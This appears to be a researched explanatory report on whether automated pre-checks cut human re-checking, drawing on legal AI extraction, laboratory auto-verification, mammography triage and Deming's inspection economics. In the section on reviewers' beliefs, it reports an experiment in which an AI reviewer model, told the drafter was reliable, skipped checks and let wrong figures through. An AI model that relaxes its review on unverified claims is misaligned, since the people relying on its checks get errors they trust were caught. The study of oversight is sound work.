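# Whether automated pre-checks reduce the human re-checking that AI outputs need

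## What is a pre-check, and what counts as less human checking?

An automated pre-check is software that inspects an output or a decision before any person looks at it. The re-check is a person's later inspection of the same output. Clinical laboratories, breast-screening programmes, banks and audit firms all use pre-checks, and language models have created new demand for them because they produce text and extracted data faster than people can read them. Organisations hope that pre-checks will shorten the re-check, or make it unnecessary for some outputs. Whether they do depends on how an organisation uses the pre-check's result and on what it counts as checking.

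Before a client buys a company, lawyers read its contracts, filings and employment papers and pull out the facts that matter. Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Room to Report*, describe LEXI, a system they are building with a German law firm for this work. A language model reads each document and answers a list of set questions, such as which law governs the contract. With each answer, it quotes the passage it relied on word for word and gives the page number. The software then searches the document for that passage and highlights it on the page for the lawyer only if it finds it. The lawyer confirms, corrects or rejects each answer, and no answer enters the client's report before that.

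The passage search is the pre-check, and the lawyer's confirmation is the re-check. The search confirms only that the quoted words exist. If a contract gives one party 90 days' notice and the other 30, and the model quotes the wrong sentence, the search will still highlight it even though the answer is wrong. In a first test, an expert found all 41 sampled answers correct, but the test did not include the passages. Hübers and colleagues have yet to time the lawyers' review, so it is not yet known whether the highlight saves them time.

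### Four arrangements

An organisation can use the same pre-check in four ways. It can release passing outputs automatically, so that no person checks them. It can replace one of two human checkers with the pre-check, which leaves one human check. It can use the pre-check for triage, which can remove a human check or only shorten it, depending on the design. Or it can show the pre-check's flags to a person who still checks every output, which can shorten the checks but not remove any.

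Clinical laboratories are the standard example of automatic release. A specialist who verifies a blood result by hand considers the patient's age and diagnosis, the time the sample was taken, warnings from the analyser and the change since the last result, as *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes. Auto-verification software applies fixed rules instead, and a result that passes is released without human review. In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, 75.2% of 57,488 specimens passed. In an earlier trial run, two senior technologists checked an audit sample of 151 passing results, a random 1 in 30, and found no missed errors. This is reassuring, but a sample of 151 with no errors is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%.

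Software can also reduce human checking by discarding outputs before anyone reviews them. Nie and Ye (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a verifier that discards AI-written solutions to hard problems before an expert reads them. It left experts with 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than competing voting methods did, at the same low limit on valid solutions lost. Discarding a valid solution is a serious mistake because no expert will see it.

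Triage uses the pre-check's result to decide how much human checking each output gets. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening, software scored every mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) counts this as triage, along with designs in which nobody reads the lowest-scoring images. For those images, triage is automatic release, because no person has a chance to notice a tumour the software missed.

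Many European screening programmes use double reading, in which two people judge each image independently. Software can replace one of them. A person still sees every image, but disagreements between the reader and the software go to arbitration, which adds back some of the human work.

In the remaining arrangement, the pre-check flags possible problems but a person still checks everything, as with LEXI. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026) describes another example from banks' know-your-customer checks, which vet clients' identity and finances. A model adds a remark to any extracted field that seems ambiguous, but analysts still confirm or correct every field because regulation requires it. The time saved can be small. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* reports on 11 radiologists and 18,680 chest X-rays.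 The mean reading time was 13.3 seconds per image when the radiologists could see the software's results and 14.8 seconds when they could not. They were faster on images in which the software found nothing (10.8 seconds against 13.1), but not on those in which it marked an abnormality.

### Rules, scores and judges

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, covers three kinds of pre-check in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). The simplest is an exact rule, which requires the output to follow a set format, fall within a plausible range, cite its sources or add up. A rule gives the same result every time, and anyone can see why an item failed. But a rule can miss a plausible wrong value, as when an invoice adds up but is the wrong invoice. Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, calls consistency checks necessary but not sufficient. *Hybrid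 AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, acknowledges that such a value can pass every measurable check and then needs a second reader or a cross-check.

A learned classifier is a model that scores each output using patterns it picked up from past examples. Someone must choose the score at which an output counts as suspect, and may choose it to reach a certain workload. Dahlblom's 2023 simulation with Swedish breast images, one of the 13 studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled, used a threshold chosen so that about half the examinations would need no reader. Simulated detection was 8.19 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 8.60 when two radiologists read every examination.

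A language model can also check an output, with or without seeing the source, for problems that are hard to define by rule, such as whether a summary distorts the minutes of a board meeting. In the FRC guidance, the system can accept the output, reject it or pass it to a person based on the reviewing model's verdict. The guidance favours a reviewing model that is independent of the first where possible, since a different model may catch what the first one missed. However, a different model may also misread the same clause in the same way and fail to catch the error.

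Working systems mix these kinds of check. *LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the Canadian bank BMO that tests financial documents against business rules. For an arithmetic rule, a language model writes the formula, ordinary software computes it, and a second model compares the formula with the rule. For every other rule, a language model judges directly whether the document complies. A "pass" in the results can therefore rest on either a calculation or a model's judgement, and a reviewer has reason to treat the two differently.

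### Right and wrong flags

Take 1,000 figures from a set of contracts, 50 of them wrong, and a pre-check that flags 135. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Figure is wrong | Figure is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the check catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of correct items that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The other 95 correct figures are flagged by mistake, and these false alarms outnumber the 40 real finds by more than two to one because correct figures are far more common than wrong ones. Of the 865 figures that pass, 10 are wrong, a residual error rate of about 1.2%. If nobody looks at those 865 again, all 10 become escaped errors, meaning errors that remain when someone uses the output.

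Missed errors and false alarms rarely have equally serious consequences. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026), which tested language models on screening names against a reference list, describes a missed match as a regulatory incident and a false alarm as an operational cost.

Sensitivity figures also depend on which errors were counted, so a check that catches every error of the types it can detect may still miss many others. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI flags on payments in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. When the software caught every error of the types it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the study's target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 27, because people could still find errors of other types.

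### Four measures of human checking

The most common measure is the share of items that a person sees. Ahuja uses a strict version called the review burden, which is the share that people must inspect to keep escaped errors within a limit, here 1% of extracted elements. The burden was 100% when language models gave no confidence in their answers, because reviewers had nothing to sort by. It fell to 49% when the models cited sources and stated a confidence, and to 44% when each model also re-read its own work. Escaped errors stayed within the limit in all 20 set-ups at full review, in 17 at 49%, and in 16 at 44%.

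A pre-check can reduce the time people spend on each item without reducing the share of items they check. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, German radiologists still read the examinations that software had tagged as normal, but they spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds for examinations without a tag. The study could time readings only in the group that used AI, so some of the difference may be because normal images are quicker to read.

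Total hours include the work a pre-check adds through false alarms, arbitration and audit samples, as well as the work it saves. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with software for 45,602 women at two London centres. Human readings halved, but arbitrations rose by 53%. Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time fell by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, but on that assumption their printed counts give a fall of about 34%. After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the software and 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% with it and 96.5% without. Both sensitivity figures are low because the count includes cancers that surfaced up to three years later.

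Even an accurate count of reading hours can overstate the saving if reading is a small part of the job. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimates that halving the readings in Norway would free 3.3 person-years, reducing screen-reading from 9% to 4.5% of the radiologists' work. If the share of women called back for further tests rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra appointments would take more time than the halved reading would free.

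Attention is the hardest of the four to measure. A log shows that a lawyer opened a document and pressed "confirm", but not whether the lawyer compared the figure with the source, and attention can fall even where search time does not. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a language model review AI-written briefs with nine figures each. When told that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. A log would show every brief as reviewed in both conditions. The result is not direct evidence about people.

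These measures can give very different results for the 1,000 contract figures. Suppose a lawyer takes 2 minutes to compare an unflagged figure with its source and 4 minutes for a flagged one, and that this comparison catches 90% of errors. Under automatic release, the lawyer checks all 135 flagged figures and an audit sample of 65 released ones. If the lawyer instead looks at all 1,000 figures with the flags shown, they spend only 1 minute on each unflagged figure.

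| | Figures seen | Minutes per figure seen | Total hours | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-check | 1,000 | 2.0 | 33 | 5 |
| Automatic release with audit | 200 | 3.4 | 11 | about 13 |
| Flags, everything seen | 1,000 | 1.4 | 23 | 5 to 9 |

Automatic release cuts the number of figures the lawyer sees by 80% but the hours by only two-thirds, because each one takes longer on average. More than half of the remaining time goes to false alarms. If the pre-check only flags figures and the lawyer still looks at all of them, the hours drop by 30%. In that case, 5 errors escape if the lawyer's quick look at unflagged figures catches as many errors as a slow one would, and 9 escape if it catches only half the errors among them. If the lawyer does not speed up on unflagged figures, the total rises to 38 hours, more than with no pre-check.

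None of the effort columns distinguishes a good pre-check from skipped work. Lijo illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which two analysts receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief. One compares it with the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and hands it in after 6, which saves 28 more minutes but leaves both wrong figures in the brief. Lijo divides the minutes saved by the extra errors let through to find how long an escaped error can take to fix before the saving becomes a loss. In the contract example, automatic release saves 1,330 minutes and lets through about eight more errors, so it saves time overall only if an escaped error takes less than about 160 minutes to fix. A misspelt street name probably takes less than that, but a wrong notice period discovered after the client has bought the company probably takes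 longer.

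## How much checking can a pre-check save in principle?

Scaled up to 10,000 outputs, the contract example has 500 wrong ones. The pre-check flags 1,350 outputs, of which 400 are wrong, and passes 8,650, of which 100 are wrong. The error rate is nearly 30% among flagged outputs and 1.16% among those that passed.

Since 86.5% of the outputs passed, reviewers could skip 86.5% of the checks if an error rate of 1.16% is acceptable. That depends on how long a check takes and how much trouble a missed error causes.

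### Checking everything or nothing

Factories have long faced the same choice with deliveries of parts. The best-known answer comes from the statistician W. Edwards Deming, whose *Out of the Crisis* (1986) has a chapter on minimizing the total cost of inspection and defects. If inspecting a part costs k1, a defective part that gets into the finished product costs an extra k2, and a share p of the parts is defective, then not inspecting a part costs p × k2 on average. The factory should therefore inspect every part if p is greater than k1/k2 and none if p is smaller. Inspecting half the parts is never the cheapest choice, because if inspecting one part saves money, so does inspecting all the others like it.

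The book's Spanish edition, Deming's *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, describes several cases. In one, a television maker was testing every integrated circuit at 30 cents each. Replacing a faulty circuit later cost $30, so testing would break even if 1 in 100 were faulty, but only 1.5 in 10,000 were. The tests lost the company about 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits. In another case, a bank was right to check every transaction. A check cost 25 cents, a later correction cost $500, and 1 transaction in 1,000 was wrong, which was twice the break-even rate.

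To apply the rule to the 10,000 outputs, suppose that a check takes 10 minutes and always finds any error, and that an escaped error takes 590 minutes longer to fix than one caught in time. The break-even rate is 10/590, or 1.7%. Without a pre-check, the reviewer should check everything, which takes 100,000 minutes. With a pre-check, the error rate among the passed outputs is below break-even, so the reviewer checks only the 1,350 flagged ones, which takes 13,500 minutes. Checking time falls by 86.5%, but the 100 escaped errors add 59,000 minutes of repair time, so the total of checking and added repair time falls by only 27.5%.

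If a check takes 5 minutes instead, the break-even error rate drops to 0.85%. The error rate among the passed outputs is above that, so the reviewer should still check all 10,000 outputs. Under Deming's rule, the same pre-check can save 86.5% of the checking or none of it, depending on how long a check takes.

The rule assumes conditions that AI outputs often don't meet. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists four, including that the factory tests the final product and that a defective part always makes the product fail. Most reports and summaries get no comparable test, so an error may surface only when a client relies on it. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the formula but points out that the cost of letting a defect through is hard to estimate because most of it is damage to reputation.

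Checks also miss errors. Deming warns that people checking paperwork may find only half of the mistakes, or two-thirds at best. A check that finds half the errors is worth half as much, so the break-even rate doubles. The 5-minute check would then no longer be worth doing on the outputs that passed.

### Choosing how long to check

A reviewer can look at an output for thirty seconds or for half an hour. Lijo, an independent researcher, modeled this choice in October 2026. In the model, if an output contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find one. With κ at 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15, with fewer found in each extra minute than in the one before. The formula comes from naval search theory of the 1940s.

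A caught error takes R minutes to repair, and an escaped one costs c minutes later. If a share q of the outputs is wrong, the first minute of checking saves about q(c − R)/κ minutes of later trouble. That value shrinks by the factor e^(−V/κ) as the search goes on, and the reviewer should stop when another minute of checking saves only a minute. This gives a checking time of

V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R).

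When q is below q†, even the first minute of checking is not worthwhile, so the reviewer should not check. The threshold q† has the same form as Deming's break-even rate, with the average search time in place of the cost of an inspection.

After V minutes of checking, a share e^(−V/κ) of the errors remains, so the share of outputs with an escaped error is q × e^(−V/κ). With the checking time above, this equals q†, whatever the initial q. If the outputs improve, a well-informed reviewer checks them for less time, and just as many errors escape. The escape rate falls only once q drops below q† and checking stops.

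Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, which gives q† = 0.85%. These values give the following results for the 10,000 outputs.

| | Outputs | Share wrong | Minutes each | Total minutes | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-check | 10,000 | 5% | 8.9 | 88,748 | 84.7 |
| Flagged | 1,350 | 29.6% | 17.8 | 23,991 | 11.4 |
| Passed | 8,650 | 1.16% | 1.6 | 13,431 | 73.3 |
| Flagged and passed together | 10,000 | 5% | 3.7 | 37,422 | 84.7 |

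Checking time falls by 58% rather than 86.5% because each flagged output takes twice as long to check as an output did before, and the reviewer still spends a minute and a half on each unflagged one. The number of escaped errors does not change.

If passed outputs were released automatically, without a quick look, checking would take 23,991 minutes, 73% less than without a pre-check. But 111 errors would escape, 27 more than with the quick look. Those extra errors would add about 15,750 minutes, while skipping the quick look would save 13,431, so the quick look is narrowly worth having.

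Organisations with more to lose from an error should also expect a smaller percentage saving from a pre-check. If an escaped error means 6,000 lost minutes instead of 600, every output needs 11.6 more minutes of checking, with or without a pre-check. The pre-check still saves about 51,300 minutes, but that is 25% of a total of 204,600.

### What the 58% depends on

Lijo assumes that each output has at most one error that matters, that repairs work, and that the reviewer decides in advance how long to look. He also assumes that the reviewer knows the true error rate and counts the full harm from an error that gets past review, even if it falls on someone else.

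Reviewers may have good reason not to count the full loss from a failure. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and check the result. They use the same kind of detection curve as Lijo, but separate the worker's interests from the institution's. In their worked example, the worker's loss from a failure is half the institution's. The worker can then gain from delegating with little or no checking while the institution loses. A small difference in skill at spotting errors can also change which option is best for the worker.

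For the 10,000 outputs, a reviewer who treats an escaped error as a loss of 300 minutes, when the real loss is 600, will not check the passed outputs at all. Checking time falls from 53,200 minutes without the pre-check to 19,200 with it. Escaped errors fall from 172 to 123, which is still more than the organisation would want.

The results also depend on the shape of the detection curve. Lijo tried two alternatives, and under both the formula for checking time failed and the escape rate was no longer constant. If reviewers stop at the first error they find, the escape rate falls from 0.84% when 2% of outputs are wrong to 0.60% when 30% are. This change is small, and its direction is reassuring for flagged outputs.

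A more serious problem is that κ is the same for every error. A pre-check is likely to catch the obvious ones, such as an invoice that does not add up, and leave the plausible ones for the reviewer. Suppose the average time to find an error among the passed outputs rises from 5 minutes to 6. The reviewer should then spend 46 seconds on each passed output instead of 93, because each second of checking finds fewer errors. Above about 6.8 minutes, checking the passed outputs stops being worthwhile and all 100 of their errors escape. Total checking time is then 73% lower than without a pre-check, so the saving looks better when the remaining errors are harder to find.

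When the stakes are higher, harder errors increase the right checking time instead of reducing it. If an escaped error results in a loss of 6,000 minutes and the remaining errors take twice as long to find, the right checking time for each passed output rises from 13.1 minutes to 19.4. A reviewer who does not realise that the remaining errors are harder to find will not adjust in either case. In the original example, that reviewer would still spend 93 seconds per output but would find 14 of the 100 errors instead of 27.

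### When two checks miss the same errors

In the extreme case, the pre-check misses an error that the reviewer cannot find either. Suppose each misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the reviewer misses 20% of the errors that the pre-check let through, so 4% of all errors get past both, or 20 of the 500. If they miss the same errors, 20% get past both, or 100 of the 500. In between, the share is 4% + 16% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of only 0.25 doubles the share from 4% to 8%.

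Overlap also determines how many errors a re-check finds. If the misses are independent, re-checking the passed outputs finds 80 of the 100 remaining errors. If the misses are identical, it finds none, and the organisation could stop re-checking without letting more errors through. An audit of released outputs might not reveal these errors, because the auditor could have the same blind spots.

The 4% figure also holds only if someone fixes every error the pre-check flags. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses a fifth of the correct flags, 80 flagged errors remain along with the 20 unflagged ones, for a total of 100. That is the same number as when the reviewer works without a pre-check.

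Deming recommends a stricter arrangement for critical calculations. Two people work separately from clean, legible copies, without seeing each other's methods or results, and a machine compares the answers. If each makes one error in 1,000, they will both be wrong on the same item about once in a million. Even then the comparison will usually catch the error, because it fails only if both arrive at the same wrong answer. Deming also tells both people to stop at any figure they might misread, since a smudged digit could lead both to the same mistake.

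Two language models reading the same bad scan may make the same error unless someone tells them to stop when a scan is bad. How often their errors coincide has to be measured. A person who knows that an output passed the pre-check is not judging it independently either, and may look less closely as a result.

### When false alarms add work

In Lijo's model, 950 of the flagged outputs are correct, and the reviewer spends 17.8 minutes on each. That comes to 16,900 minutes, or 45% of the remaining checking time. A pre-check that caught the same errors without false alarms would cut checking time by 78% instead of 58%.

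The model leaves out any other effect of a false alarm, but Lijo notes that one can add repair time. If the reviewer takes each false alarm for a real error and spends 10 minutes on a repair before noticing that the output was right, the saving drops to 47%. If the pre-check also flags 30% of correct outputs instead of 10%, checking takes 62,300 minutes and the needless repairs take 28,500. The total of 90,800 minutes is more than the 88,700 needed without a pre-check.

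When errors are rare, a pre-check can increase human checking and still be worth using. Suppose only 0.5% of the 10,000 outputs are wrong. This is below the 0.85% threshold at which checking becomes worthwhile, so without a pre-check nobody should check anything, and all 50 errors escape. The pre-check flags 1,035 outputs, and because nearly 4% of those are wrong, they are worth checking at 7.6 minutes each. Human checking rises from nothing to 131 hours, so an organisation that bought the software to reduce its review hours would see it as a failure. But escaped errors fall from 50 to 19, which saves more than twice as much time as the checking takes.

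### When the reviewer is wrong about the error rate

A reviewer who overestimates the outputs' quality will check less, save time and let more errors through. Lijo proves that this holds for any detection curve, which makes it his most secure result. Suppose the reviewer of the 10,000 outputs has no pre-check and believes 0.5% are wrong when 5% are. The reviewer checks nothing, which saves 88,700 minutes, and all 500 errors escape instead of 85. When the harm from those errors is also counted in minutes, the organisation loses a net 15.6 minutes per output. If the reviewer instead believed the outputs were ten times worse than they are, the organisation would waste only about 7 minutes per output.

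Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers, with no human participants. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short financial briefs with nine figures each, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed the briefs and could look up each figure in the company's filings. Lijo told the reviewer to count each lookup as 3 minutes of lost time and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures would therefore take 27 minutes and be worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

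In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs were wrong, but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. At 3%, an unchecked brief would lead to 18 minutes of later trouble on average, less than the 27 minutes a full check takes, so skipping the check was sensible given the false rate. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, it made at least one lookup in every brief. Using the times in the instructions, the false rate saved an average of 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later trouble. All of that trouble came from wrong figures the reviewer didn't look up, because it corrected every error that a lookup exposed.

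Warning reviewers to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 further reviews with this warning added to the instructions, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment supports only part of the model. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, as Lijo predicted. But in 96% of those reviews it checked either all nine figures or none, which is closer to Deming's rule than to a gradual increase. Because nine lookups were enough to check everything, no errors escaped from fully checked briefs, whereas the model implies that some always will. This difference matters for outputs short enough to check completely. The results come from one reviewer model, one kind of brief and planted errors.

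### Proving that checking can stop

Claude Haiku 5.5, the language model that drafted briefs for Lijo, made no errors of its own in 140 of them. When k full checks find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/k, or about 2.1% for 140 briefs. This is below the 4.5% break-even rate, so at those costs the review could have been skipped.

An organisation therefore needs about 3/q† audits that find no errors to show that the error rate is below q†. With q† at 0.85%, the exact number is 352. If an escaped error takes up 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the number rises to about 3,600, more than a third of the 10,000 outputs.

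A good pre-check can easily fail this test. If its residual error rate is 0.5%, safely below the threshold, the chance that 352 randomly chosen passed outputs are all correct is only 17%, so the audit will usually find at least one error and the organisation will have to audit more. At the 1.16% rate of the main example, the chance of a clean result is below 2%, so the test correctly fails that pre-check almost every time. The test also depends on auditors finding every error, and their time counts against the saving.

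A clean result is weak evidence about next month if the error rate changes. Deming's rule assumes a stable process, and he insists that even a factory that has stopped inspecting should keep looking at some of its deliveries. When quality swings unpredictably around the break-even rate, Deming recommends rules from a 1982 doctoral thesis by Joyce Orsini. If a defect costs between 10 and 1,000 times as much as an inspection, the factory tests 200 items from each batch and inspects the whole batch if it finds a defect. Under that rule, the 8,650 passed outputs would avoid a full inspection only about one time in ten.

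Papadakis, who worked on inspection technology in manufacturing, applied Deming's rule to several factory cases. The aim was to improve each process until inspection could stop, but several processes did not improve enough over a long period, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

### The limit set by review time

If people have to review every output, review time limits how much AI can speed up the job. Lijo calculates this limit for GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks. An expert needs 404 minutes on average to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt. The review figure is an estimate based on the time spent on grading. GPT-5, a model from 2025, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. Even if every draft were perfect, drafting and review would take 113.5 minutes, at most 3.56 times as fast as working by hand. A model that answered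 instantly would raise the limit only to 3.7 times. If the expert had to redo every draft that was not rated better than an expert's work, the job would be only 1.12 times as fast.

A pre-check can raise that limit because it shortens the review. If it cut the 109 minutes of review by 58%, as in the main example, the limit would rise to about 8 times. Nobody has measured such a saving on GDPval, and AI outputs for its long professional tasks may contain more errors that software cannot spot.

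*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) argues that better tools reduce the human effort per unit of work, but total effort still grows with the amount of work. Liang acknowledges that this follows almost directly from the assumption that people must inspect some fixed share of what an AI system produces. The exception is work that software can check completely, such as code with adequate tests or mathematics with formal proofs, where human checking need not grow with the output. The pre-check in the main example is far from complete. It reduces the average human check from 8.9 minutes to 3.7, but 20,000 outputs would still take twice as long to check as 10,000.

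## Where have automatic rules and spot checks replaced checking everything?

Hospital laboratories and clinical trials used to have people re-check every item. Many laboratories now let software release results that pass a set of rules, and many trials compare only part of their data with the patients' records. Researchers in both fields have looked for errors these methods miss.

### How a blood result passes

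Suppose a laboratory measures a patient's potassium at 4.8 mmol/L, which is within the healthy range. At the Turkish university hospital in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, software would check this result against eight rules at once. If the result broke any of them, the software would send it to a specialist with a note of which one.

Some of the rules concern the measurement. The laboratory regularly tests control samples with known values, and if those come out wrong, the software stops releasing results. It also holds a result if the analyser reports a fault, such as a clot in the sample, or if something in the sample interferes with the test. For example, burst red blood cells leak potassium, which makes the potassium reading too high.

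Other rules concern the value. It must be within the range the analyser can measure and not so extreme that the patient may be in danger. It must also fall within a limit range, which for most tests is the healthy range plus an allowance for measurement error, but for potassium is the healthy range alone. A consistency rule then compares the value with the patient's other tests. For example, potassium above 7 with low calcium suggests that EDTA, an additive in some blood tubes, got into the sample.

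The remaining rule, the delta check, compares the result with the patient's previous one if that is no more than 90 days old. The largest change it allows, in per cent, is

1.96 × √2 × √(CVA² + CVW²),

where CVA is the variation of the measurement and CVW is the natural variation within one person. The √2 is there because both the old and the new result vary. For potassium the limit is 14.4%. If the patient's last result was 4.4, the change is 9% and the software releases the new result. If it was 4.1, the change is 17%, and a specialist has to decide whether the patient's condition has changed or someone has mixed up two samples. The factor 1.96 means that about 1 in 20 patients whose potassium has not really changed will exceed the limit by chance, so the rule has false alarms built in.

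These rules all look for signs that something has gone wrong, rather than comparing the result with the patient's true potassium level, which nobody knows.

### Counting tests and counting tubes

At the Turkish hospital, the software released 71.1% of test results but only 21% of tubes. The laboratory reports all the tests from a tube of blood together, so a tube counts as released only if every test passes. If each test had an independent 71.1% chance of passing, a tube with five tests would pass 18% of the time.

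The normal range for a lab test usually covers 95% of healthy people, so a healthy person who takes 20 independent tests has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one result outside its normal range. Similarly, if a company extracts 20 fields from each contract and each field independently has a 95% chance of passing, only about 36% of contracts will pass on every field.

The gap is smaller when the same specimens fail several tests. In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, the five thyroid tests had pass rates from 83.2% to 91.4%. If failures were independent, about 56% of specimens would have passed all five, but 75.2% did. A thyroid disorder tends to disturb several hormones at once, so a specimen that fails one test is more likely to fail others. Failures overlapped much less among the four blood-clotting tests at a hospital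 in Shenyang that Wang, Peng and colleagues (2019) report on in *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*.

| Laboratory | Tests | Single tests released | Whole samples released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Çanakkale, Turkey | Chemistry and hormones | 71.1% | 21% |
| Beijing | Thyroid, up to five per sample | 83% to 91% | 75.2% |
| Shenyang | Clotting, four per sample | 91% to 96% | 78.9% |

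Whether the 21% or the 71.1% is closer to the work saved depends on what the specialist does with a failed sample. Titus (2022) reports in the magazine CAP Today that software at the Mayo Clinic in the United States can hold a potassium result affected by burst cells and release the rest of the panel, so the specialist deals with only one result. If the laboratory holds the whole report, or the specialist reads all of it to make sense of one odd value, the 21% is closer.

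Pass rates also depend on the patients. In *Development and assessment of autoverification system for routine coagulation assays*, Limpornpugdee, Tanticharoenkarn and colleagues report that software at a large Bangkok hospital released 63.3% of 159,183 clotting tests. The rate was 69.2% for outpatients and 56.3% for inpatients, who are sicker. At the Turkish hospital, the software released 97.7% of LDL cholesterol results but only 47.9% of glucose results, partly because the laboratory often didn't know whether the patient had fasted. The software also held results that had been abnormal but steady for days, because a value outside the limit range fails even if the delta check finds no change.

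These hospitals measured how soon results came out, not how long specialists worked. In Turkey, the median time for routine tests fell from 80 to 68 minutes, but the share of late results fell only from 6.4% to 5.8%. In Bangkok, the median time for all clotting tests fell by about 5 minutes. Software can cut most manual releases without making results much faster, because running the tests takes most of the time.

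### Errors among the released results

The Beijing thyroid laboratory found no errors in its audit of 151 released results, but the true error rate could still have been as high as about 2%. At that rate, about 860 of the 43,224 specimens that the software released over the next three months would have had errors.

The evidence from Bangkok is better because staff there checked every result by hand while the software was on trial. In October 2023 the software would have released 6,111 results, of which 7 (about 0.1%) needed action. It would have held 3,681, of which 419 needed action. The other 89% of held results were false alarms, many of them from an analyser that was oversensitive to slightly underfilled tubes.

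All the missed errors in Bangkok were partial clots, which can form in a badly mixed tube and distort the clotting time. Limpornpugdee and colleagues report that the average distortion was within the allowable error of 15%. But of 16 missed samples checked against fresh blood, half had one of the two clotting times off by more than that. The hospital found no harm to the patients it followed up.

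The 0.1% may also be too low. Staff noticed the clots because a clot turned up in a second tube, taken from the same patient for a blood count. Only about half of the clotting tests came with a blood count. If clots are as common among the rest, the true rate is about twice as high.

Safety can also be measured by how often specialists agree with the software. In *Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results*, Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić had seven specialists at a Croatian laboratory judge 246,579 results. The software's criteria would have released 198,879 of them, and the specialists objected to 45, or 0.02%. This test was far larger than the one in Beijing, but it measured agreement, and specialists can't detect a partial clot any better than the software can when the result looks plausible. Agreement also varies between specialists. *The effect of auto-verification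 on turnaround time* cites an earlier Turkish study in which seven reviewers' agreement with the rules ranged from minimal to moderate.

The largest safety claim is based on an absence of complaints. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* that a Chinese laboratory company released over 3.5 million reports automatically without a single clinical complaint. But doctors complain only about errors they notice, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that the reports were correct. Even if only 1 in 1,000 had been wrong, there would have been over 3,500 wrong reports. The Bangkok hospital had no incident reports about automatically released results after its system went live, yet a review of 7,588 such results found 14 from partly clotted samples.

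The Turkish hospital's 71.1% figure measures only how much work its rules removed. The hospital did not compare manual and automatic decisions for every sample, so it could not calculate how many bad results the rules let through.

### Testing and maintaining the rules

The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), an American standards body, has published two guidelines on automatic release, AUTO10-A in 2006 and AUTO15 in 2019. They advise each laboratory to fit the rules to its own patients, to test them before use and to release results only after the control samples pass. ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, requires laboratories to test the system before using it. According to Miler and colleagues, the 2022 edition also requires them to assess the risks to patients. China's national recommendation specifies at least three months of testing or 50,000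 reports, and then a yearly re-check of at least ten working days or 5,000 reports.

The Turkish laboratory spent about six months testing the software. Its staff fed it invented results on both sides of every threshold, then real samples, and then samples they had spoiled on purpose. Specialists still released every result by hand, while a column beside each one showed what the software would have done. This exposed a rule that was too loose. Small changes in voltage or water quality were shifting salt measurements by too little to trigger the delta check, and the software was passing them. The laboratory narrowed the limits. It also relaxed a rule that had held very low values of some substances, because specialists always approved them.

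Jin and colleagues built the trial period into the software. Each time a specialist releases a report that the rules have passed, a counter goes up by one. If the specialist has to correct the report because a rule is wrong or missing, the counter returns to zero. Automatic release starts only when the counter reaches a target, such as 3,000. A run of 3,000 clean reports puts the error rate below about 0.1%, at least for errors a specialist can see.

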